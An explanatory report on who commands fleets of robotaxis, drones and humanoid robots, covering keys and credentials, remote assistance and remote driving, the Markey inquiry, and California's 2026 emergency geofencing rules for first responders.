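# Command authority and credential control over large fleets of deployed robots

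## What does it take to command a fleet of robots?

A robot fleet is a set of machines of one kind that take instructions or software from the same central system. Robotaxis, drones, four-legged inspection robots and humanoid robots increasingly run this way. The central system, or fleet server, sends commands, collects status reports and distributes new software. The maker builds the machines and usually signs their software. The operator, which may be the same company, runs the machines day to day. Boston Dynamics, for example, makes the four-legged robot Spot, and the businesses that buy Spot operate it.

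Commanding a fleet of robots takes command authority (a recognised right to give the order), a credential that the robots accept as proof of that right, and a working technical means of reaching them. Many of the failures and disputes over robot fleets begin when a person or organisation has only one or two of these, which is common.

### Fleet sizes in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), probably close to every car Waymo had at the time.

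Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 500 cars in the city of Wuhan before it suspended service there on April 1, 2026. By August 3 passengers could again hail its cars in three districts, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

Figures for humanoid robots are less certain. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier. The Chinese maker AgiBot shipped over 8,600 of them, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Other counts for the same six months vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from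 a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. The head of a national industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). IDC's and Counterpoint's counts are fairly close, so a figure in the low-to-middle twenty thousands seems safest.

Shipments are also a weaker guide than robotaxi counts to how many robots a company commands. Every Waymo car takes its instructions from Waymo. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but that total does not show how many of them still connect to a server that AgiBot runs.

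### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

A radio message alone does not reliably identify its sender. Cryptography can prove who sent it, and nearly all cryptography depends on keys, which are numbers too long to guess.

The simplest arrangement is a secret key that sender and receiver both hold. The sender runs the message and the key through a formula that yields a short tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This is fast, but its drawback for fleets is that anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A person who extracts the key from a machine can forge orders that the machine will accept.

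A key pair removes that drawback. One half, the private key, stays with its owner. The other half, the public key, can go to anybody. The private key turns a message *m* into a signature *s*, and the public key tests whether *s* fits *m*:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = yes or no

The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature *s* and nobody has changed the message *m* since. Deriving the private key from the public key would take impractically long. A robot that stores only the public key can therefore check orders, and a thief who takes the robot apart learns nothing that would help forge them. The risk moves to wherever the private key is stored. If that key signs commands or software for a whole product line, a single theft affects every machine that relies on the matching public key.

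A certificate is a short statement that ties a public key to a name, signed by an issuer that the machine already trusts. Tokens are cruder and more common. After a successful login, a server gives the user's application a token, a piece of data that the application presents with every later request. Anyone who holds a token can generally use it, so tokens should expire quickly.

All of these can prove identity, a step engineers call authentication. Permission to act is separate and is called authorisation. An office badge may prove that its holder works in accounts and still not open the server room. Tesla's *Authentication*, a guide for outside developers who write software for its vehicles, describes how permission is set by "scopes", labels on a token that limit what its holder may do. One scope covers a car's location, another covers charging, and a third covers commands such as unlocking.

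### The path of one order

Suppose an operator in an office wants a robot on a distant factory floor to walk over to a pressure gauge. Tesla lets outside applications send commands to customers' cars, so it has published a good account of the first half of the path a command takes. Boston Dynamics has done the same for the second half with its robot Spot. The two systems differ, but together they make a reasonable model of the whole path.

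To command a robot, an operator first logs in and receives a token from the server. A click on the screen then sends a message that names a machine and an action. Under Tesla's *What is Fleet API?*, a developer's account needs a verified email address and a second login factor. The car's owner decides which applications get access and can withdraw it at any time.

The fleet server makes the next check. Tesla's server forwards a message to a vehicle only if the application presents a valid token (Tesla, 2024). *ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes a stricter check for robots that use ROS 2, a common set of robot software. The server ignores everything from a client except the login until the client has authenticated. After that, it passes on only the kinds of message that the integrator has listed in the system's configuration.

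The message then crosses a network that the operator may not own. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts*, an application can reach Spot over a direct Wi-Fi link, a company network or the internet. Encryption hides the command and exposes tampering, but like every other stage it adds some delay. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of machines that rely on remote computing, counts the time for sensing, transmission, queueing, computation and the final movement as one total. A security measure that makes a control loop miss its deadline can make the machine less safe.

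The machine's own computer should check each command again when it arrives. A Tesla car carries out a command only if it can verify it with a public key on the car's own list, and the owner has to approve each application's key before it joins that list. If an application has a valid token but no approved key, Tesla's server accepts its commands but the car rejects them. This second check is important for fleets because someone who controls only the server can't forge an outside application's commands. However, commands can also change the list of accepted keys, so the power to edit the list ranks above the power to use any key on it.

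A genuine command may still arrive late or conflict with someone else's. *Spot SDK Intro*, by mikelikesrobots, explains that the robot Spot compares the time on a command with its own clock and rejects the command if the gap is too large. Only one client at a time can control Spot, and it must hold a "lease" to do so. Holding the lease doesn't mean that a client ought to be in control. The company DroneDeploy makes software that can run Spot, and a request for the lease in that software takes it by force from any client that already has it.

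Whether a command is accepted can also depend on the machine's condition. Tesla lets an application sound a car's horn remotely only when the car is in park. Ali and colleagues argue that robots need broader checks, because even an authentic, encrypted command may rest on corrupted data or an old map. They say a robot needs to be able to reject orders that arrive too late, breach its safety limits or conflict with its sensor readings.

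The last requirement is motor power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a software stop that relies on regular check-ins. Every registered stop device must be in contact with the robot before its motors can have power, and the robot cuts that power if any device misses a check-in or withdraws permission. Boston Dynamics also advises developers to send movement commands that expire quickly and to keep resending them, so that the robot halts if the controlling program crashes.

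The robot therefore stops when it loses contact with its controller, which is a sensible default for a robot dog in a factory. Even so, Spot drops to the floor if its motors lose power abruptly, and Boston Dynamics recommends having it settle first. Stopping is less obviously safe elsewhere. A car that stops may be in a traffic lane, so robotaxi engineers aim instead for a minimal risk condition, such as parking at the roadside. Reaching it requires the car to keep driving for a while without help.

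### Six kinds of command

Orders to a fleet differ widely in how much they change and for how long.

| Command | What it changes | What the machine still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a task | The goal, such as a pick-up or an inspection | Chooses its route and movements |
| Give advice (remote assistance) | One decision, such as whether to pass a blocked lane | Goes on driving |
| Drive remotely | Steering, braking or speed | Very little, apart from any built-in emergency stop |
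| Set a geofence | The area the machine may enter, until someone redraws the map | Everything inside the boundary |
| Change software | The rules behind all its other behaviour | Whatever the new software provides for |
| Disable | Whether it runs at all | At most, comes to a safe stop |

Remote driving gives the most complete control over a single machine, but it scales badly because a distant driver needs a fast, steady connection and can normally handle only one vehicle at a time. Ali and colleagues sort control tasks by how quickly they must be done, from balance, which needs corrections within milliseconds, to route planning, which can take minutes. They conclude that collision avoidance and emergency stops have to stay on the machine or very near it, while a distant server can reasonably handle scheduling, shared maps and software updates.

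The slow commands are therefore the ones that suit a central server, and they can also reach every machine at once. An operator can send a new boundary to 4,000 cars as easily as to one. A software change gives the most control, because it can alter the checks that the machine applies to all later orders. Ali and colleagues draw the same distinction for keys. A stolen status-report key exposes information, a stolen command-signing key allows unauthorised movement, and a stolen update key can spread an unsafe controller.

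Permissions should follow these differences, but they do so unevenly. Ali and colleagues recommend tying each role to its physical consequences. A monitoring user would see data but send nothing. An engineer could upload new control software but not approve its release, and an operator could trigger an emergency fallback but not change the code. Tesla's scopes are coarser. Its vehicle command scope covers unlocking, remote start, adding or removing drivers, live camera access and scheduling software updates. An owner who wants an application only to unlock the doors has to grant all of these permissions, although scheduling an update gives much less power than writing one.

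*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a finer scheme for robots that send requests to one another. It decides separately whether a robot may make a request, whether the receiving robot may carry it out, whether the request may override the receiver's own schedule, and whether the exchange must be recorded. Overrides are exceptional and limited in scope. If one robot may direct a second, and the second may direct a third, the first does not gain authority over the third by default. That rule would matter in a large fleet, where one compromised robot could otherwise use its neighbours' authority.

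### Right, credential and ability

Command requires three things, and a robot can check only the credential. The right to give an order comes from ownership, contract or law, none of which a robot can inspect. If a thief has a valid key, the robot can't distinguish the thief's orders from the owner's.

GitLab's public security advisory *Tesla Fleet Telemetry allows spoofing telemetry for arbitrary vehicles* describes a flaw in the server software that receives status reports from Tesla cars. Someone who had obtained the private key and certificate of one compromised car could use them to send reports as any other car. The flaw gave no control over the cars, but an operator who acts on false reports may well send the wrong orders.

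The usual remedy for a stolen credential is to revoke it, so that servers and machines stop accepting it. Tesla's guest access, for instance, ends automatically when someone drives the car with a key card, and the owner can also withdraw it remotely. For larger systems, Ali and colleagues want operators to plan for the machines as well as the keys, deciding before a theft whether the machines should carry on under reduced local control, refuse updates from the server or go into a fallback mode.

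An operator can have both the right to command its robots and the credentials to do so, and still be unable to command them. On the evening of March 31, 2026, a fault in the cloud system of Baidu's Apollo Go left a number of its cars stuck on the road in Wuhan with passengers inside, according to 凤凰网. Baidu had every right to move the cars and presumably held every credential for them, but that night it had no working way to command them.

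The Wuhan police had authority over the blocked roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, which suggests, but does not prove, that the officials could not move the cars remotely themselves. Giving police their own credentials would let them do so, but would also create another set of credentials that could be stolen.

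## Who gives instructions to robotaxis, drones and humanoids?

Robotaxis have the best-documented chain of command of any robot fleet, largely because of a US senator's inquiry. In February 2026, Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles on American roads: Aurora, which runs freight trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. Markey (2026) asked each company 14 questions about the remote staff who help its vehicles, including how often they step in, whether they can drive the vehicles, where they work, how long signals take to reach them and what protects the connection from intruders.

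The companies answered by letter, and Markey's staff followed up with several of them. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the results on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report draws only on what the companies chose to write, so it is good evidence of what they admit but weaker evidence of what happens in their control rooms. The letters also vary a lot in detail, with Waymo's running to ten pages and Nuro's to three.

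### What the companies would not say

All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility replied that its figures were proprietary and potentially misleading because companies count sessions differently. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it reveals little, since the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Motional gave no total but reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026.

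May Mobility has a point about comparability, but that is an argument for a common definition. Regulators could write one.

Waymo has published enough to set an upper limit on how much remote help each ride gets. *Advice, not control* (2026), a Waymo blog post from February, reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any moment, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The time spent helping cars on the road must be lower, because those hours include idle time and routine jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. So Waymo can't be driving its cars remotely for most of each trip. Agents could still make several short interventions on every ride, and a staff of that size can fall behind when many cars need help at once.

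### Advice and remote driving

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for remote assistance to a shared pool of staff. The system assigns the request to an agent with the right certification, who may answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software compares the suggestion with its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool.

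Other companies describe similar systems. Motional's agents can approve a car's plan, propose another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area, or tell the car to stop. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, but they have no connection to its steering or brakes. Zoox's staff watch the whole fleet and give guidance when a car requests it. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the road safely if nobody answers a request.

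Tesla goes further, stating in its reply that its remote staff can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, lock its doors, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality before accepting any input. Tesla presents remote control as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services, which is a real advantage because a stuck car can block an ambulance.

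Waymo has a much narrower tool for the same problem. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. In February Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, Baidu's Apollo Go and another Chinese company, WeRide, use actual remote driving.

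Tesla's remote drivers have crashed at least three times. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the company's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety:

| Date | Place | What happened under remote driving | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
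| January 2026 | Austin | Car hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Car left a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

Both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt in Houston. All three crashes happened below Tesla's speed cap, which probably limited the damage. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that didn't. Tesla has not published the number of successful interventions, so nobody outside the company can work out how often remote interventions end in a crash.

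Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part. Two such crashes had already happened when Tesla replied on March 26, but its letter did not answer that question. The public learned of the crashes in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the narratives in its crash reports.

### Delay, distance and licences

A remote worker sees the road after a slight delay, called latency, and the worker's answer also reaches the vehicle slightly late. The companies gave these figures for one-way latency, in milliseconds (ms).

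| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph a car travels nearly 4 metres in 250 ms and almost 8 metres in 500 ms, May Mobility's worst case. Waymo defends its figures by arguing that such delays matter much less when an agent is answering a request from a car that has already stopped than when someone is steering. The extra 100 ms for overseas staff is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to read and answer a request.

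Tesla gave no figure for its delay, which would be more useful to know because Tesla's staff actually drive the cars. Even at 10 mph, a car moves more than a metre in 300 ms.

Markey also objects to where the staff are located. Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines through contractors. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses overseas staff. The Philippine agents need a local driving licence, not an American one, though Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. A US-based team handles the most complex work, such as responding to collisions.

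Markey's February letter warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. According to the companies, this overstates what an agent can do. Waymo's agents have no steering controls or pedals, can use only the functions they are certified for, and can't change their own permissions. But their answers still affect what the cars do, and a bad answer can cause a traffic violation.

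### The school bus in Austin

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A case in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of that promise.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped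 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Markey's office treats the case as evidence against the companies' promise, and it is right on the facts. The kind of advice probably explains what happened. When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against its own sensors. Waymo has published video of a car that put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the car asked about the bus because its software couldn't settle the question itself, so it had little basis for overruling a wrong reply. An agent who answers a factual question like this has in effect made the decision. Waymo could reduce the risk by keeping a car still until a second agent confirms that a bus is inactive, though this would delay traffic somewhat.

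In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the software is formally in charge. The industry's definition doesn't count this as driving. Waymo points to a 2025 audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that its programme fits the industry's best practice for remote assistance. A consortium of companies wrote that best practice, and Aurora led the effort to define the terms. The audit is therefore decent evidence that Waymo's staff don't steer, but it doesn't show whether the definition is good.

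In his report, Markey asks whether the agent in the Austin case lacked a US licence or was working over a slow connection. Neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, so the overseas licensing policy did not apply, and moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented the error. A 150 ms delay is also unlikely to explain why the agent misjudged a bus that was standing still.

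Remote staff do not explain most of Waymo's trouble with school buses either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces earlier cases to the software alone. After an update in the autumn of 2025, a car could stop for a bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and needed no one else's consent because it owns them all. Most of the incidents that NHTSA is now examining came after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked.

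Waymo published its reply to critics, *Advice, not control*, on the same day that it answered Markey. In the post, Waymo says its service does not rely on remote drivers. It also rejects Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents respond to single requests and do not monitor any car continuously. This fairly answers the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars, and the staffing figures support it. However, the post doesn't mention the Austin bus incident five weeks earlier or give a figure for how often the cars request help.

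Remote staff can help after something has gone wrong. After a Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, and his office announced that he was preparing a bill on staff location, delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules would probably help most, because nobody can judge the rest without the missing numbers.

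### Drones: pilots, operators and commanders

A small civilian drone usually has a pilot in a much fuller sense than a robotaxi does. Under Part 107, the main US rule for commercial drone flights, each flight has a "remote pilot in command", who must hold a federal certificate and has the final say over the flight. The operator may be the pilot's employer, such as a survey company or a fire department. Britain formally separates the two roles by requiring a flyer ID for the person who flies and an operator ID for the person or organisation responsible for the drone.

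A drone's maker has no place in this legal chain, but it writes the software that carries out the pilot's commands. For more than a decade, software from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, stopped its drones from crossing geofences around airports and other sensitive sites, even when the pilot commanded it. A pilot with a legitimate reason to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the area.

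DJI gave up that veto in the United States in January 2025, when its apps replaced no-fly zones with warnings that pilots could acknowledge and then keep flying. The warnings were based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DJI had already made a similar change in parts of Europe. The company argued that the FAA does not require geofencing and that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight. It is also awkward for a private foreign company to decide where Americans may fly.

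The main argument against the change is that many hobbyists don't know the rules, and a warning is easy to dismiss. Brendan Schulman, who once ran DJI's policy work, criticised the decision on safety grounds. Days before the announcement, a hobbyist's drone had put a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. That collision happened under the old system, so it is not evidence against the new one, but it shows the damage one careless flight can do. Enforced zones probably prevented some accidents, but they also left a private company to decide on exceptions.

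DJI's decision to lift a restriction through software changed what pilots could do with drones they already owned, and the pilots had no say in it. A maker that can lift a restriction through software can presumably restore it the same way.

Part 107 also allows a pilot to command only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Light shows, in which hundreds of drones form pictures in the sky, depend on such waivers. The pilot of a show starts and supervises a programme, while software flies each drone.

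In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would shift responsibility for drones flying beyond any pilot's sight from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would answer for the whole service, while flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in when necessary. A company with a basic delivery permit could have up to 100 drones active at once. The coordinators' job would be much like that of a robotaxi company's remote staff and would raise the same questions about workload.

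Military drones have a longer chain of command. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, for instance, has a pilot who flies it and a sensor operator who handles its cameras and guides its weapons. A separate crew near the runway often handles take-off and landing, while a crew that may be on another continent controls the rest of the flight by satellite. Both crews act under a commander, who decides the mission and the rules for using force. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not set a number of people per drone.

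Ukraine's war with Russia has reduced the number of people needed to operate each drone. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to run small groups of drones, typically three at a time. A crew of three people did work that would otherwise have needed nine. People still chose the target area and authorised the attack, while the drones coordinated when each would strike. The commander's authority is unchanged, but each order covers more machines and leaves more of the detail to software.

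### Humanoids: the app, the cloud account and the remote worker

Like a drone, a humanoid robot may belong to the person who uses it, but it may also depend on its maker's servers and staff, as a robotaxi does.

Both the owner and employees of the company 1X can direct NEO, a home robot that 1X opened for orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. The owner assigns chores by voice or through a phone app. When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body remotely.

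1X said that an employee can't connect without the owner's approval, that the owner can mark areas of the house as off limits, that the software can blur people in the video, and that lights on the robot show when a person is in control. These are sensible measures, but most of them run on software that 1X writes and updates, so owners have to trust the company to keep them working.

Remote control is also more central to NEO than 1X's phrase "expert mode" suggests. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before its launch, a person controlled it during every chore she saw. 1X says openly that one reason for these sessions is to collect data that teaches the robot to work alone. A young humanoid company therefore has some reason to want more sessions, at least for a while, whereas a robotaxi company wants its cars to ask for help as rarely as possible.

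Other makers play down the role of remote workers. Figure introduced a home robot, Figure 03, in October 2025 and presents it as running on the company's own neural network, Helix. Figure still has a strong link to every robot, because it designed them to send back large amounts of data for training. It then sends new behaviour learned from that data to the whole fleet as software.

Warehouse and factory robots get many of their instructions from other software. Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit moves plastic crates, sells a cloud service, Arc, that lets customers manage their robots and connect them to their existing inventory systems. An employee may set the day's priorities without giving any robot an individual order. Boston Dynamics announced the production version of its humanoid Atlas in January 2026. Atlas can work on its own, under a remote human operator, or from a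 tablet. It connects to a factory's systems through the company's fleet software, Orbit, and Boston Dynamics says that a task one robot learns can be passed to all the others.

The cloud account is therefore the most powerful ordinary control in a workplace, because someone with the right permissions can use it to redirect all the robots, while a person with a tablet directs only one. Markey's questions would also suit humanoid makers. Buyers would want to know how often a remote person takes over, where that person sits and what the robot will refuse to do, but makers seldom publish these details.

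### Who can advise, drive, update and stop each machine

In the table, "unknown" marks a power that the companies' public statements leave unclear. The last column excludes orders from police and cities, which usually have to go through the operator.

| Machine | Who can advise it | Who can drive it remotely | Who can update it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Waymo's remote staff | Nobody in normal service; a US team has an unused 2 mph tool for stopped cars | Waymo | The car itself, or a passenger who asks it to pull over; whether remote staff can halt a moving car is unknown |
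| Tesla robotaxi | Tesla's remote staff | Tesla's remote staff, up to 10 mph | Tesla | The car itself, or a safety monitor if one is aboard; remote stop unknown |
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox vehicles | Each company's remote staff | Nobody, according to the companies | Presumably each company; details unknown | The vehicle itself; Motional's staff can also tell a car to stop |
| Apollo Go and WeRide robotaxis | Unknown | Company staff, according to Changing Lanes | Unknown | Unknown |
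| DJI civilian drone | Anyone assisting the pilot, such as an observer | The pilot | DJI supplies updates and the user installs them | The pilot; whether DJI can do so is unknown |
| US military drone (Reaper) | Commanders and intelligence staff | The flight crew | The military and its contractors; the division between them is unknown | The crew, on its own judgement or a commander's order |
| 1X home humanoid (NEO) | The owner | 1X staff, with the owner's approval | 1X | The owner; whether 1X can do so alone is unknown |
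| Warehouse or factory humanoid (Digit, Atlas) | The customer's staff and software | A remote human for Atlas; unknown for Digit | Presumably the maker; the customer's say is unknown | Staff on site; the maker's power is unknown |

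## When can police, cities and regulators override a fleet?

Police officers and city officials normally hold no credential that a robotaxi will accept. To move one, they have to ask the company that runs it. Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies to answer such requests within 30 seconds and to send their whole fleet away from an emergency when an official orders it.

The legislature passed the underlying law, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. Its emergency provisions are now section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw publishes in full. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, then wrote matching duties into regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026. Some of those regulations applied at once, but the emergency duties all began on July 1.

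### California's emergency rules

A police or fire department that wants to send geofencing orders first notifies the company, which has 30 business days to explain how to send them. After that, an official who faces an emergency can send the company a location, such as an intersection or a set of coordinates, and a length of time. The company must, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The order lapses when the time runs out, unless an official extends it.

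San Francisco argued for that automatic ending. An early draft of the California DMV's regulations would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it lifted the closure. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected, also on behalf of the police and fire departments, that dispatchers would have to spend time cancelling old orders. The DMV agreed and restored the legislature's version, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

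The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release, puts the duty more strongly, saying that cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. But the cars have no deadline for leaving, and one boxed in by traffic couldn't meet one. According to Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, about a dozen Waymo cars sat for hours in gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge after the July 4 fireworks, some until their batteries ran out. Nobody had sent a geofencing order, so the incident doesn't prove the article's claim that the rule can't work, but the article is right that an order sent after the roads had filled would have achieved little.

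An official can contact the company about a single car by phoning a dedicated emergency line or speaking through a voice link on the vehicle. The company must connect the official to a member of its remote staff within 30 seconds. The limit addresses delays like the one during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, when a dispatcher who called Waymo about its stopped cars waited on hold for 53 minutes.

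| Order | Who may give it | Who carries it out | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave or avoid an area | Police, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials | The company, by an instruction to its fleet | Two minutes to issue the instruction |
| Stop or move one car | The same officials, by phone or voice link | The company's remote staff | 30 seconds to answer, none to move the car |
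| Drive one car by hand | Police and firefighters at the scene | The officer, if the car has an override | None |
| Restrict or suspend the service | The DMV | The company | Immediate for an "imminent hazard" |

Companies do not have to build a manual override, but if a car has one, they must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. According to PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), a report from a research group for police leaders, an officer in the driver's seat of a Waymo car still has to call the company, either by phone or with a button on the steering wheel. The officer can drive once the car is in manual mode.

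In California, Waymo's remote staff should now be able to halt a moving car, which the company's public statements left unclear. Section 38751 requires that remote staff be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Because the list uses "or", a company might argue that one of the three is enough. The DMV's rules leave less room for that argument. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, follow first responders' instructions and bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. The DMV also told the committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so staff overseas can do this work.

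The California DMV requires a redundant network for the link between a company and its cars, but the emergency duties listed in its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* include no such requirement for the line that first responders use. San Francisco raised this weakness, and it seems to remain. That line may be under the most strain in a large emergency.

### Limits on what cities can order

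An emergency here means a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. Parades, funeral processions and football games would not normally qualify, but the police officials PERF interviewed in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco had the most trouble with these events, because officers close streets and change the usual flow of traffic. For planned events, cities still depend on the companies' cooperation.

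Cities also have little say over whether a service starts. A company applying for a California permit must tell local authorities in writing which roads, dates and hours it will use, but doesn't need their consent. Texas bars its cities from regulating self-driving vehicles at all. In 2023 Austin set up a working group of city agencies, including police, fire and transport, partly to find ways to solve problems with the companies. Austin's police rate Waymo higher for willingness to meet than for openness. In one case, Waymo reported that its video showed a car behaving normally, but an officer's body camera then showed the car breaking the law.

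Traffic tickets have been another gap, because a driverless car has no driver to cite. California officers can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. After a traffic stop, the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The notice works more like a report to the regulator than a ticket, since it carries no set penalty. According to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with one.

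The League of California Cities wants stronger rules for robotaxis. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote for the League that companies have no duty to send anyone to the scene when a car blocks a road. SB 1246, a bill to set standards for remote operators and local technicians, was awaiting a vote in the Assembly in August.

### Is the order genuine?

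Section 38751 has no procedure for confirming that a geofencing order came from an emergency official. The official may use any "commonly available communication methods", which would include a phone call or an email. The company must then act within two minutes, with no exception for an order that looks doubtful.

The DMV's regulations require a company to certify that its vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". Those defences would not stop a forged geofencing order sent to the company, because the company would believe it and send its fleet a genuine command with valid credentials.

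The checks depend on local arrangements, which were fairly informal when PERF described them in December 2025. Austin's dispatch computer automatically emailed the companies about major fires. For police incidents, the department suggested that companies watch its public feed on X for certain keywords. San Francisco's dispatchers sent automatic geofences for some types of incident and phoned the companies whenever they rerouted buses. Phoenix police also phoned the companies, and found it slow. Waymo's hotline asked callers for their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and its location. Most of those details identify the car. Waymo may well run other checks on callers that it doesn't publish.

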